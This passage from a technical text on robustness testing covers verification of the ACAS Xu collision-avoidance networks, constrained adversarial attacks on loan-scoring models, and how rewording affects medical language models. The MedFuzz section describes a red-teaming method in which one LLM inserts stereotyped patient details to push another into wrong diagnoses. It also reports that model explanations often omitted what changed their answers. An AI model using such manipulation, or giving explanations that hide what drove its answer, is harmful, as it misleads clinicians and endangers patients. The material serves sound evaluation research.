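A clever search can do much better than random sampling. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest in which programs try to prove or refute properties within a time limit. One entrant, SobolBox, uses only the network's inputs and outputs. It spreads test points evenly over the region and then searches around the points that gave the most extreme outputs. It found 42 of the 47 violations in the ACAS Xu problems. Another entrant, SuperSimple, searches for violations with PGD, the attack from the kidney study. It found all 662 known violations in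 a set of 1,080 problems about classifying sentences, but none in a set that researchers had built to hide violations from such attacks. The contest's winner, α,β-CROWN, found 45 in that second set.

### What a proof leaves out

The property itself may be wrong. When 35 networks violated property 2, the researchers judged the behaviour acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. A property that is too weak is more dangerous than one that is too strict, because an unsafe network can be proved to satisfy it without any warning of the problem. For example, property 3 excludes "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead, but a network that always turned the wrong way would satisfy it.

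Sensor errors can also take the input outside the region. Property 3 covers distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet. If the intruder is 1,790 feet away and the sensor reports 1,850, the network receives an input that the proof does not cover. To allow for errors of up to 100 feet, the tester would have to prove the property for distances from 1,400 to 1,900 feet, and widen the ranges for the angles and speeds in the same way.

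ACAS Xu deals with sensor uncertainty in a way that creates a further gap. According to Julian and colleagues, it considers several possible positions of the intruder and chooses the advisory with the best weighted average score. Suppose there are two equally likely positions, and the network gives these scores, where lower is better:

| | Clear of conflict | Weak left | Weak right |
|---|---|---|---|
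| Position A | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Position B | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Average | 2 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

"Clear of conflict" does not have the best score in either position, but it has the best average. A proof that the network satisfies property 3 therefore does not carry over to the whole system. Property 5 is safer in this respect, since an advisory with the best score in every position also has the best average.

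The properties also concern one decision at a time, while avoiding a collision takes many. An aircraft that alternated between weak left and weak right could follow every advisory and still fly almost straight at the intruder. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, published in 2020, pointed out that nobody had proved that the networks prevent all collisions. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, then analysed an approximation of the full loop, in which each advisory changes the aircraft's position and so the next input. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to advisories, ideal manoeuvres and an intruder that flies straight. They found the networks unsafe even under these assumptions, which favour the system.

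### Rounding and faulty verifiers

A proof usually treats the network's calculations as exact, but a computer rounds after almost every operation. Two processors may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different scores. If two advisories have nearly equal scores, this can change which one is chosen. Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic, for speed. Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated error but acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct proof.

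The organisers of the 2026 contest changed their rules because of this problem. They had previously accepted a counterexample if it violated the property within a small tolerance, so one program's proof and another's counterexample to the same property could both count as correct. Now they rerun each counterexample in a fixed software environment. If it violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the program that found it keeps its points, but the counterexample no longer counts against another program's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases can still depend on how a particular computer runs the network.

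A developer can allow for rounding by proving a margin. If the winning advisory beats the others by at least 0.01 throughout the region, and the aircraft's computer changes each score by at most 0.001, the gap can shrink by no more than 0.002, so the same advisory still wins. Storing the weights at lower precision after the proof creates a different network, so the developer then has to bound how much the scores differ or repeat the proof.

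Verifiers can also have bugs. Eight of the 13 programs in the contest's main track gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong, either a false proof or a "violation" without a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer and NeuralSAT gave 94. Some false proofs may go unnoticed. One program, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 properties of a set of small vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The creators of that set had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so the contest was unlikely to expose a false proof. A tester can reduce the risk by using two independent verifiers, and the organisers hope eventually to require proofs that other software can check.

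### How far verifiers reach now

ACAS Xu has become easy to verify. The contest extended properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks, for a total of 186 checks. Three programs completed all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per check, including the five on which Reluplex had timed out. They found that the property holds in 139 checks and fails in 47. One of the three, Vibecheck, came second overall. Its two developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

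The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on a selection of problems:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 of 62 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 36 of 45 |
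| Everyday objects (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The largest network has a perfect score and the small transformers have the lowest, so size alone does not determine whether a proof is possible. The number of inputs that may change explains part of the difference. Some of the VGG-16 properties allow changes to a single pixel, and the robustness properties for aircraft parts allow changes to between 2 and 16 inputs. Architecture matters too, because a transformer contains operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the transformer and CIFAR-100 sets exclude problems that a simple method could prove.

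A problem also counts as solved when a program finds a violation. This was the result for all 36 solved traffic-sign problems, and no program proved any sign safe from small pixel changes. Developers can train image networks to be easier to verify, but this tends to make them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe one such network for small photographs, which classifies 83.5% of clean images correctly. A verifier could also prove for 66.0% of the images that no change of up to 2/255 per pixel value would alter the correct answer. When the limit was 8/255, a network of the same design classified 57.2% of clean images correctly, and the proof succeeded for 35.5%.

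These perturbations are also much simpler than fog or a dirty lens. One set of problems uses a more realistic change, the movement of an indoor robot's camera, and α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the set's 100 properties. But the movements are on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre. For an image network, a tester may therefore have to choose between proving a property for tiny changes and testing a sample of realistic ones. With ACAS Xu, the tester can prove properties over hundreds or thousands of feet because the five inputs are physical quantities.

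### What aviation regulators ask for

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving robustness properties of neural networks. It is a companion to the draft on statistical methods. Because the standard covers method, the developer still has to work out which properties are right for a particular aircraft.

In 2025 EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reports that the proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. The 2025 proposal is meant for AI that assists people or works in a team with them. An unmanned aircraft controlled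 by a neural network without human supervision seems to fit neither category. In its guidance on AI, EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which an AI component will operate, but does not prescribe the tools for doing so.

Developers can also change the design to make certification easier. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a hybrid that keeps part of the lookup table as a backup. A verifier divides the input space into boxes along the table's grid and checks whether every advisory the network could give in each box agrees with the table. The system can then use the table wherever the check fails. In an earlier study of this design, the network agreed with the table about 95% of the time, and the stored part of the table took up at most 162 kilobytes. But the networks needed 122 to 218 megabytes, more than the 120 megabytes that Julian and colleagues considered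 safe for older aircraft computers.

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes using a binary decision diagram instead of a neural network. The diagram stores the table as a sequence of yes-or-no questions and merges branches that lead to the same result. The use case and the data stay the same, but the tester no longer has to bound any ReLUs.

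## Scoring loan applicants from tabular data

Lenders use credit-scoring models to estimate how likely an applicant is to repay a loan. The model's input is a row in a table, with one column, or feature, for each fact about the applicant and the loan. The ACAS Xu networks also take only a few inputs, but those are all physical quantities, while a loan application mixes amounts, categories and values that the lender computes from other values. The applicant can also change some of these on purpose.

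Several robustness studies use a public dataset of about 1.2 million loans from Lending Club, an American lender. In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) derived 47 features from the data and trained models to predict which borrowers would fail to repay. About 20% of the borrowers failed to do so. The neural network and the random forest, a collection of decision trees, both reached an AUROC of 0.72. The data include only loans that Lending Club granted, so nobody knows whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

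### Why a small change in every feature makes little sense

The attacks on tissue slides could move every colour value by the same small ε because the values all measure the same kind of thing, and an image with slightly different colours is still an image. The fields in a loan application measure different kinds of things, and even a small change to one can make the application invalid.

Suppose a tester rescales every feature to run from 0 to 1 and allows each to change by up to 0.01. If monthly income originally ran from 0 to 20,000, it can change by up to 200. If age ran from 20 to 80, it can change by up to about seven months. But home ownership is either 0 or 1, so changing it by 0.01 gives a value that could not appear on an application form.

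Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, give a similar example from fraud detection. They ask whether raising a payment from $200 to $201, or sending it from an iPhone instead of an Android phone, is an imperceptible change. The question has no clear answer, and it may not matter, because a fraudster can also profit from a change that anyone would notice, as long as the software misses it.

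Derived features add another problem. Take an applicant who earns 3,000 a month and pays 900 of it on debts, a ratio of 0.30. An attacker who wants the model to see a ratio of 0.25 has these options:

| Change | Income | Debt payments | Ratio | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 900 | 0.30 | yes |
| Change only the ratio | 3,000 | 900 | 0.25 | no |
| Pay off a debt | 3,000 | 750 | 0.25 | yes, at a cost |
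| Earn more | 3,600 | 900 | 0.25 | yes, with more work |

No real applicant could have the values in the second row, because 900 divided by 3,000 is 0.30. A model might well approve that row, but the lender would learn nothing about real applicants from the result.

### The feasible set

A tester can exclude such records by limiting the attack to a feasible set, the changes that leave a possible applicant. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, define it for an application x as

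Δ(x) = {δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ satisfies Ω},

where Ω is a list of rules. For images, the first condition is usually enough. For tables, the rules fix some features, set upper and lower bounds, require whole numbers or named categories, and relate features to each other. In the Lending Club data, the 2021 study treated 19 features as fixed because the lender controls them, and found ten rules that relate features. One of them links the monthly instalment I to the loan amount L, the monthly interest rate R and the number of months T:

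I = L · R(1 + R)ᵀ ÷ ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1).

The monthly instalment on a loan of 10,000 at 1% a month is about 332 over 36 months and 222 over 60. An attack that lengthens the term must therefore also lower the instalment.

Writing the rules by hand takes knowledge of the business. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) proposes learning them from the data instead. This saves work, but a pattern in past loans may not be a real limit. If no past borrower was over 75, a learned rule might exclude a 76-year-old who is free to apply. The paper also looks for a single change that fools the model on many records. For a lender, this would be a trick that applicants could share, such as always asking for a particular loan term.

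The tester can do without many of the rules by changing only what the applicant supplies and letting the lender's software compute the rest, so that the ratio and the instalment are always consistent with the other values.

### Limiting the attack by cost

The feasible set still limits the size of a change by a distance ε, which has no natural unit when it combines income, age and home ownership. Kireev and colleagues replace it with the cost to the attacker. An attack may turn x into x′ if x′ is possible and

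c(x, x′) ≤ ε,

where c is the cost and ε is now a budget in money. If the applicant's smallest debt has ten instalments of 150 left, paying it off costs about 1,500. An applicant with 2,000 to spend can do it, and one with 1,000 cannot. Costs can also differ by direction, since it is usually easier to lower one's income than to raise it.

An attacker will not usually spend more than the attack is worth. Kireev and colleagues therefore define its utility as

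u = g(x′) − c(x, x′),

where g is the gain if the attack succeeds. If approval is worth 1,800 to the applicant, paying off the debt has a utility of 300. A larger loan may be worth more, which would justify a larger budget. Kireev and colleagues found that hardening a model against one fixed budget for every case can weaken it against attackers who spend more on valuable targets. Models hardened against attackers who weigh gain against cost did well against both kinds.

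The lender has to estimate these costs, but a lower bound is enough, because a model that withstands everyone who could make a change for 500 also withstands those who would have to pay more. Distance can still matter if an employee reviews the application, because a large change may look odd. Kireev and colleagues suggest reducing the gain by the expected loss from detection. If a false payslip carries a 10% chance of a 5,000 penalty, the expected loss is 500. The lender can make the system harder to cheat without changing the model by checking more payslips. If this raises the chance to 40%, the expected loss is 2,000, which is more than approval is worth.

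### What happens when invalid records do not count

The 2021 study by Simonetto and colleagues shows how much the rules matter. The researchers attacked 4,000 loans from the class that had not been repaid and tried to make the model predict repayment. The table gives the share of loans for which each attack succeeded:

| Model | Attack | Any record | Valid records only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | PGD | 22.2% | 0% |
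| Neural network | C-PGD | 22.0% | 9.9% |
| Neural network | MoEvA2 | 99.9% | 97.5% |
| Random forest | Papernot | 11.9% | 0% |
| Random forest | MoEvA2 | 61.8% | 41.5% |

PGD is the gradient attack from the kidney study, and Papernot is an older attack that the researchers adapted to forests. Neither accounts for the rules. C-PGD subtracts a penalty for every broken rule from the loss it tries to raise. In the example above, the penalty for changing only the ratio would be |0.25 − 900/3,000| = 0.05. MoEvA2 starts with copies of the real application, alters and recombines them, and keeps the versions that do best on three goals: a lower predicted risk, a small change and few broken rules.

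MoEvA2 found a valid record that fooled the network for nearly every loan. A tester who ran only PGD would underestimate this risk, concluding that attackers could fool the network for about a fifth of bad loans if every record counted, and for none if invalid records were removed. The tester therefore needs to exclude invalid records and also use an attack that searches among valid ones. The researchers tried to repair PGD's records afterwards, but the repaired records no longer fooled the network.

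*Robust Machine Learning Against Adversarial Attacks* (Silva, 2025), a master's dissertation with a case study on network traffic, also found that attacks succeed less often when the altered records are valid. This drop does not show that the models are safe, because most existing attacks were designed for images.

The 2024 study's Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) combines an improved gradient attack with MoEvA2, a slower search used only where the gradient attack fails. The next table shows the percentage of bad loans that five kinds of neural network still flagged under different attacks. LowProFool ignores the rules. BF* is a graph search related to Kireev and colleagues' method, but here the researchers measured changes by distance instead of money. The last column comes from *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a public benchmark of more than 200 trained networks.

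| Network | Clean | LowProFool | BF* | CAA | CAA, hardened network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 69.2 | 61.1 | 7.9 | 70.3 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 0.0 | 63.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 67.0 | 52.6 | 2.4 | 10.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 66.4 | 53.0 | 53.6 | 12.1 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 67.4 | 49.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The five networks' clean scores differ by about 3 points, and their CAA scores differ by more than 50. Testing with LowProFool alone would have suggested that all five were safe. In *TabularBench*, Simonetto and colleagues also found that for networks with ordinary training, robustness to attacks that ignore the rules did not predict robustness to attacks that follow them.

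The last column counts only bad loans, so a network that flagged every applicant would score 100, and one of the TabNet versions in the benchmark did flag practically everyone. Part of the hardened TabTransformer's improvement also comes from flagging more applicants. Its precision and recall imply that it flags about 51% of them, compared with 45% before hardening. Overall accuracy can mislead in the opposite direction. The hardened TabNet in the table flags almost nobody, yet it classifies about 80% of applicants correctly because about 80% repay. A lender should therefore also measure how many good applicants the model refuses.

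The same type of network can give very different results on other tables. Under CAA, the ordinary TabTransformer's score fell from 93.6% to 8.9% on phishing web addresses but only from 95.0% to 94.0% on malicious software. On network traffic from hijacked computers, where the data have 360 rules, its score did not fall. Some of this apparent robustness reflects a short search. With ten times as many search steps on the traffic data, the attack reduced the scores of two other networks, RLN and VIME, to zero, while TabTransformer and STG remained robust.

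### Testing with random noise

Lenders also have reasons unrelated to attackers for testing their models. Applicants round their incomes, bills vary from month to month, and a model that has fitted chance patterns in its training data may give very different scores to nearly identical people. Prakash R, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), who work in model risk management at the American bank Wells Fargo, propose a test for this in *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*. The views in the paper are their own.

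They add random noise to each numerical feature in proportion to its standard deviation. With a budget of 5%, a feature with a standard deviation of 1,000 typically moves by about 50. The noise follows the correlations in the data, so two bills that usually rise together also tend to rise together in the test. The researchers make K = 100 noisy copies of each customer and compute

volatilityᵢ = √( (1/K) · Σₖ (ŷᵢₖ − ŷᵢ)² ),

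where ŷᵢ is the prediction for customer i and ŷᵢₖ is the prediction for the k-th noisy copy. They then average this over all customers. A second, adaptive version adds less noise where many customers have similar values.

They compared three models that predict whether credit card customers in Taiwan will default:

| Model | AUROC | Volatility | Volatility, adaptive noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.745 | 0.422 | 0.118 |
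| XGBoost | 0.778 | 0.521 | 0.159 |
| Neural network | 0.765 | 0.499 | 0.149 |

XGBoost adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. It was the most volatile of the three models under numerical noise. When the researchers also changed sex, education and marital status, the neural network became the most volatile because it relied more on these features. XGBoost still had the highest AUROC on the noisy data, and the researchers preferred it overall.

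Low volatility alone doesn't make a model good, since a model that gave everyone the same score would have no volatility. A sharp change in score can also be correct, for instance if the risk really jumps after a missed payment. Prakash R and colleagues therefore look at the regions where a model is most volatile and check whether the score moves steadily in one direction or jumps up and down. XGBoost's score jumped up and down as the latest bill changed, which looks more like a fault.

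Categories have no natural distance, so the researchers treat two as close if their members default at similar rates. The default rate was 23.5% for customers with a university education, 25.6% for those with a high school education and 19.7% for those from graduate school, so university is closer to high school than to graduate school. This approach keeps the expected effect of changes on risk small, but it does not measure how easily a clerk could confuse two categories or an applicant could lie about them.

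The noise also preserves correlations but not exact rules. If a tester added it to income, debt payments and their ratio, the ratio would no longer match the other two. For the applicant above, the tester could instead change income to 3,060 and payments to 890, then recompute the ratio as 0.291. Even then, the method measures typical instability and could miss the rare combination that an attacker would look for.

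### Linear models, trees and neural networks

The model affects how a tester can search for that combination. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so a given change to a feature has the same effect on every applicant's score. If costs grow in proportion to the change and no rules link the features, the attacker can rank features by points gained per unit of money and spend the budget on the highest-ranked first. A derived feature such as the debt-to-income ratio complicates this, because an extra 100 of income lowers it more for a poor applicant than for a rich one with the same debts.

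The tester can use a gradient attack on a neural network but has to make it follow the rules. C-PGD's low success rate shows how hard this can be.

A decision tree has no useful gradient. Suppose it splits on whether a ratio in the application is below 0.28. The score is the same at 0.30 and 0.281, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack would leave the application unchanged. At 0.28 the score jumps, and the gradient does not exist. The same is true of random forests and XGBoost, which combine many such steps.

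A tester can search a single decision tree without a gradient, because each leaf covers a range of values for each feature. The tester computes the smallest change needed to reach each leaf that leads to approval, then picks the smallest of these. If approval requires a debt-to-income ratio below 0.28 and an income of at least 2,800, the applicant who earns 3,000 has to bring debt payments below 840, a cut of just over 60 a month.

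A forest's result depends on which end point an applicant reaches in each tree, and the number of possible combinations can be enormous. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph showed in 2016 that finding a successful evasion of a tree ensemble is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues later proved the same for checking ReLU networks. A tester can use an exact solver on a small ensemble but may need a search such as MoEvA2 on a large one.

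MoEvA2's success rate was 41.5% against the random forest and 97.5% against the neural network. The forest may be harder to fool, or the search may work less well because the forest's score changes in steps. Retraining on successful attacks cut the rate to 3.9% for the forest but only to 85.2% for the network. The researchers tested both retrained models with the same method they had used to harden them, so another attack might succeed more often.

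*TabularBench* covers only neural networks. XGBoost had a slightly higher AUROC on the Lending Club data than any of the five networks (0.723, against 0.709 to 0.722), so a lender could reasonably choose a model that the benchmark does not test. Newer research also covers tabular foundation models, which predict from a set of labelled examples supplied along with the new case. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) attacks them with CAA and with its gradient part alone. For such a model, the tester should also record the supplied examples, because the same network can produce different scores when given different examples.

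### When applicants or their behaviour change

A lender may use a model for years. In that time, the mix of applicants may change, which changes p(x), or people with the same features may default more or less often, which changes p(y | x). The second change is concept shift, which Cohen and colleagues described for X-ray labels, where the doctors' opinion of the outcome changes rather than the outcome itself.

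Suppose a model predicts a default rate of 10% for applicants with low debts and 30% for those with high debts, and both were right when the lender trained it:

| Situation | Share with low debts | Defaults, low debts | Defaults, high debts | Defaults overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 80% | 10% | 30% | 14% |
| Different applicants | 50% | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Recession | 80% | 15% | 45% | 21% |

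Overall defaults rise by a similar amount in the last two rows. When the applicants change, every prediction is still right, and the lender only has to plan for more high-risk customers. In the recession, defaults in each group are one and a half times the prediction, and the lender needs new outcome data to correct the model.

A common way to monitor a model would miss the recession. The population stability index compares the shares of applicants in each group before and after:

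PSI = Σ (new share − old share) · ln(new share ÷ old share).

It is about 0.42 for the different applicants and zero for the recession, because the same kinds of people are still applying. The AUROC would not reveal the recession's effect either. It rises from 0.63 to 0.64, since the model still ranks the two groups correctly. Only the actual defaults reveal the problem, and they may take months or years to occur.

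Evidence suggests that the second kind of change is often the more important one in tabular data. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, which introduced the WhyShift benchmark, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets with 86,000 model configurations and found that changes in p(y | x) were the most prevalent. None of the five datasets concerns loans, and most of the comparisons are between places rather than years. A feature missing from the table can also change p(y | x). If a factory closes and the table does not record employers, the same recorded facts will carry a higher risk than before.

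TableShift, a benchmark that Gardner, Popović and Schmidt published in the same year, has 15 prediction tasks from areas such as finance, health and education. They found that models with higher accuracy on familiar data usually had higher accuracy after the shift. Methods designed for robustness sometimes narrowed the gap between the two accuracies, but lowered accuracy on familiar data when they did. The gap was closely related to how much the overall rate of the outcome had changed. This does not show which kind of shift matters more, because both can change the overall rate, as in the example above.

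The attack studies on Lending Club data cannot answer the question either, because the researchers split the loans into training and test sets at random. A lender could instead train a model on earlier loans and test it on later ones, then compare predicted and actual defaults within groups of similar applicants. Even this test covers only people who received loans, so if the lender starts to approve applicants it would once have refused, it has no past outcomes for them.

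### When a better score is correct

Researchers who attack image models usually assume that the right answer stays the same, since a slightly altered picture of a tumour shows the same tumour. But a loan applicant who pays off a debt may have become more likely to repay, in which case the score should change.

Consider three ways in which the applicant's recorded debt payments could fall from 900 to 750:

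- The applicant hides a debt from the lender. The risk has not changed, so approval would be a mistake.
- The applicant borrows from a relative to clear the debt and will have to repay the relative. The record is accurate, but the risk may be much the same.
- The applicant clears the debt with savings. The monthly burden is lower, though so is the reserve for emergencies, and the risk may well have fallen.

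All three produce the same row in the table, so no test that uses only the row can tell them apart. The attack studies count a failure whenever the model approves an altered application for a loan that was not repaid. Some of these approvals might have been right, because a borrower with lower debts might have repaid. The reported attack success rates could therefore overstate how often the model makes a costly mistake, and the data cannot show by how much.

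Kireev and colleagues consider an attack a threat if it is possible, affordable and achieves the attacker's goal. They deliberately include attacks that change the true answer. This suits fraud detection, where a payment remains fraudulent whatever phone the thief uses, but in lending, an applicant who honestly reduces a debt would count as an attacker.

To separate the cases, the lender has to know whether a feature causes repayment or only tends to accompany it. Miller, Milli and Hardt argued in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2020) that designing a model that encourages real improvement requires solving a causal inference problem. To investigate, the lender could offer randomly chosen borrowers help with paying off a debt and compare their later defaults with those of other borrowers. If defaults fell, the tester should expect the score to improve by a corresponding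 amount, and could count either too small or too large a change as an error.

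## Answering medical questions with a language model

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a huge amount of text to predict the next word or part of a word. The same model can be used to explain a rash to a patient, summarise a record for a doctor or answer medical exam questions. Its developer usually publishes little about the training text, so the tester knows little about the data. The use case is fixed only at deployment, by the organisation that deploys the model.

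Unknown training data can distort even the score on unaltered questions. Suppose a model can work out 80% of the questions in an examination and has memorised the answers to another 10% because they were in its training text. It scores 90% on the original questions, but only 80% if rewording them prevents it from recalling the memorised answers. The lower score is the better guide to how the model will do on a patient's question, which it has never seen, even though the 10-point drop looks like sensitivity to wording.

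### What real users write

People make typing errors. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) gives the example of "diabetees", which no doctor would misunderstand. People also differ in tone. One patient plays down a pain that another describes with slang and exclamation marks. Some write in a dialect or a second language. Many add irrelevant details and tell the story in whatever order they remember it. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which the order of the information changed clinical models' performance by 5 to 18%, and the phrasing by 8 to 50%. That study used versions of Llama 2, which is now an old model.

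Users also leave out facts. *How User Framing Affects Medical AI Reliability* reports that accuracy falls most when physical examination findings or test results are missing, and a patient at home usually has neither. *Beyond MedQA* (2025) points out that exam questions supply this information, whereas a doctor who meets a patient for the first time often has to ask for it. A test that scores only the final diagnosis would penalise a model for asking a sensible question.

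How likely each change is depends on the use:

| Change | Patient's chatbot | Clinician's tool | Multiple-choice examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | common | common in hurried notes, along with abbreviations | rare |
| Tone | fear, slang, hedging | terse, sometimes sceptical of the patient | uniform |
| Dialect | common | mainly in quoted speech | absent |
| Irrelevant details | personal history, relatives' opinions | old notes copied forward | limited by the examiners' rules |
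| Missing facts | most findings and test results | results not yet back | few |
| Order | as the patient remembers it | set by the record system | case, question, then options |

One model could serve all three uses, so the differences between the columns come from the use case alone. A clinician may also add a suspected diagnosis, and *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that this can make a model's recommendations more accurate or more harmful.

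Some perturbations make sense only for a multiple-choice exam, because patients don't supply answer options. PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* describes a test in which researchers replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell by more than 25%, and that of two other models fell by about 9 to 16%. This suggests that the models relied partly on familiar patterns in the options.

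### MedFuzz

*MedFuzz* (Ness, Matton and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to test whether examination scores carry over to the clinic. It is named after fuzzing, in which software testers feed a program unexpected inputs until it fails. In MedFuzz, one language model (the attacker) rewrites examination questions to make another (the target) answer wrongly.

The questions come from MedQA, a collection based on the US medical licensing examination. The examination's rules forbid descriptions of patients that encourage candidates to rely on stereotypes. Real patients' records can contain such details, so Ness and colleagues had the attacker break this rule. The procedure for each question is as follows:

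1. The target explains its reasoning, rates its confidence in each option and answers the original question. The attack goes ahead only if the answer is correct.
2. The attacker, which knows the correct answer, studies the target's reasoning and confidence. It then adds details about the patient that might suggest a wrong option, under instructions not to change the correct answer.
3. The target answers the altered question with no memory of the earlier version.
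4. If the target is still correct, the attacker analyses why it failed and tries again, up to a fixed limit.

In one question, a six-year-old boy has sickle cell disease. The attacker added that his family was poor, that his parents were immigrants who believed in herbal remedies, and that they came from a region where another blood condition, HbC, was more common. The target switched its answer to HbC, although the blood test results had not changed.

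The attacker was always GPT-4, which also served as one of the targets. Microsoft Research's *MedFuzz* article gives the accuracy of seven targets, including these five:

| Target | Original questions | After 1 attempt | After 4 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87.4% | 74.4% | 62.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.3% | 77.4% | 66.2% |
| BioMistral-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.2% | 48.5% | 33.0% |
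| Meditron-70B | 47.7% | 29.5% | 13.4% |

After the attacks, GPT-4 and Claude both scored more than 10 points below the human average of 76.6%, though the article describes them as still comparable to human candidates. The human candidates answered the original questions, so their average does not show how well people would do on the altered ones.

Chance may explain part of the drop, because the attack stops at the target's first wrong answer. A model that answers a question correctly 95% of the time would make at least one mistake in four attempts about 19% of the time, even if the attacker changed nothing.

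To check individual attacks, Ness and colleagues replaced the added details with others of the same length and grammatical form, such as parents who are researchers instead of immigrants, and measured how much each version changed the probability of a correct answer. In the sickle cell case, none of 30 replacements had as large an effect as the attack. In the other cases they checked, at least a tenth of the replacements did. They checked only a few of the successful attacks, so it is unclear how much of the drop in the table comes from stereotypes.

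The models' explanations did not always show what had changed their answers. In about 10 to 20% of the successful attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the model's explanation mentioned none of the added details. A doctor reading one of these explanations would not have seen that the patient's background had influenced the answer.

### How wording changes advice about care

MedFuzz searches for damaging changes, but most patients are not trying to mislead anyone. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) made nine ordinary edits to messages from 61 fictitious cancer patients and 147 people who had posted health questions on Reddit. They gave the messages to GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a medical model, Palmyra-Med. From each reply they extracted the answers to three questions: should the patient manage the problem at home, should they see a clinician, and should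 they receive a test or other resource?

The researchers ran each message three times and subtracted the rate at which answers changed when they reran the original message. The table shows results for the question about managing at home, in percentage points above that rate. The last column counts cases in which the model responded to the edited message by advising the patient to stay at home, although clinicians had judged that the patient needed care.

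| Edit | Answer changed | Care wrongly reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

Answers about clinic visits and tests changed less, by about 3 points on average. The edits increased shifts towards managing at home by about 5 points. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports a 7 to 9% increase in suggestions to manage at home, but that figure is the rate of changed answers in either direction.

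Overall accuracy did not change, presumably because other answers improved. A tester who looked only at accuracy would have missed the extra patients wrongly told to stay at home. When the message contained extra spaces, the models also made about 7% more errors for women than for men.

In a second experiment, the models diagnosed 1,333 cases presented as written summaries or as conversations. Seven edits each lowered accuracy by about 5 to 9 points. The average loss was 7.6 points in long conversations and 7.5 in written summaries, although *The Medium is the Message* describes the problem as worse in conversation. Oddly, exclamation marks lowered accuracy nearly as much as a change of gender. Something common to all the edited copies, such as how the software processed them, may have contributed to the losses. Sending unedited copies through the same process would have tested this.

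### Do the effects persist?

Evaluations published in 2026 still find that rewording a case can lower a model's accuracy, although mostly in models that are no longer new. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o and four open models with ten doctors, using gender and tone edits. It took the majority opinion of three doctors on the original case as the correct answer. GPT-4o was right on 91.7% of the original cases and the doctors on 90.5%, but colourful language lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 percentage points.

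An edit might have changed the case itself, so the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the doctors' majority recommendation stayed the same. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| | Overall | Manage at home | See a clinician | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | +0.8 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
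| GPT-4o | −3.6 | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 | −0.7 | −12.5 | −19.5 |

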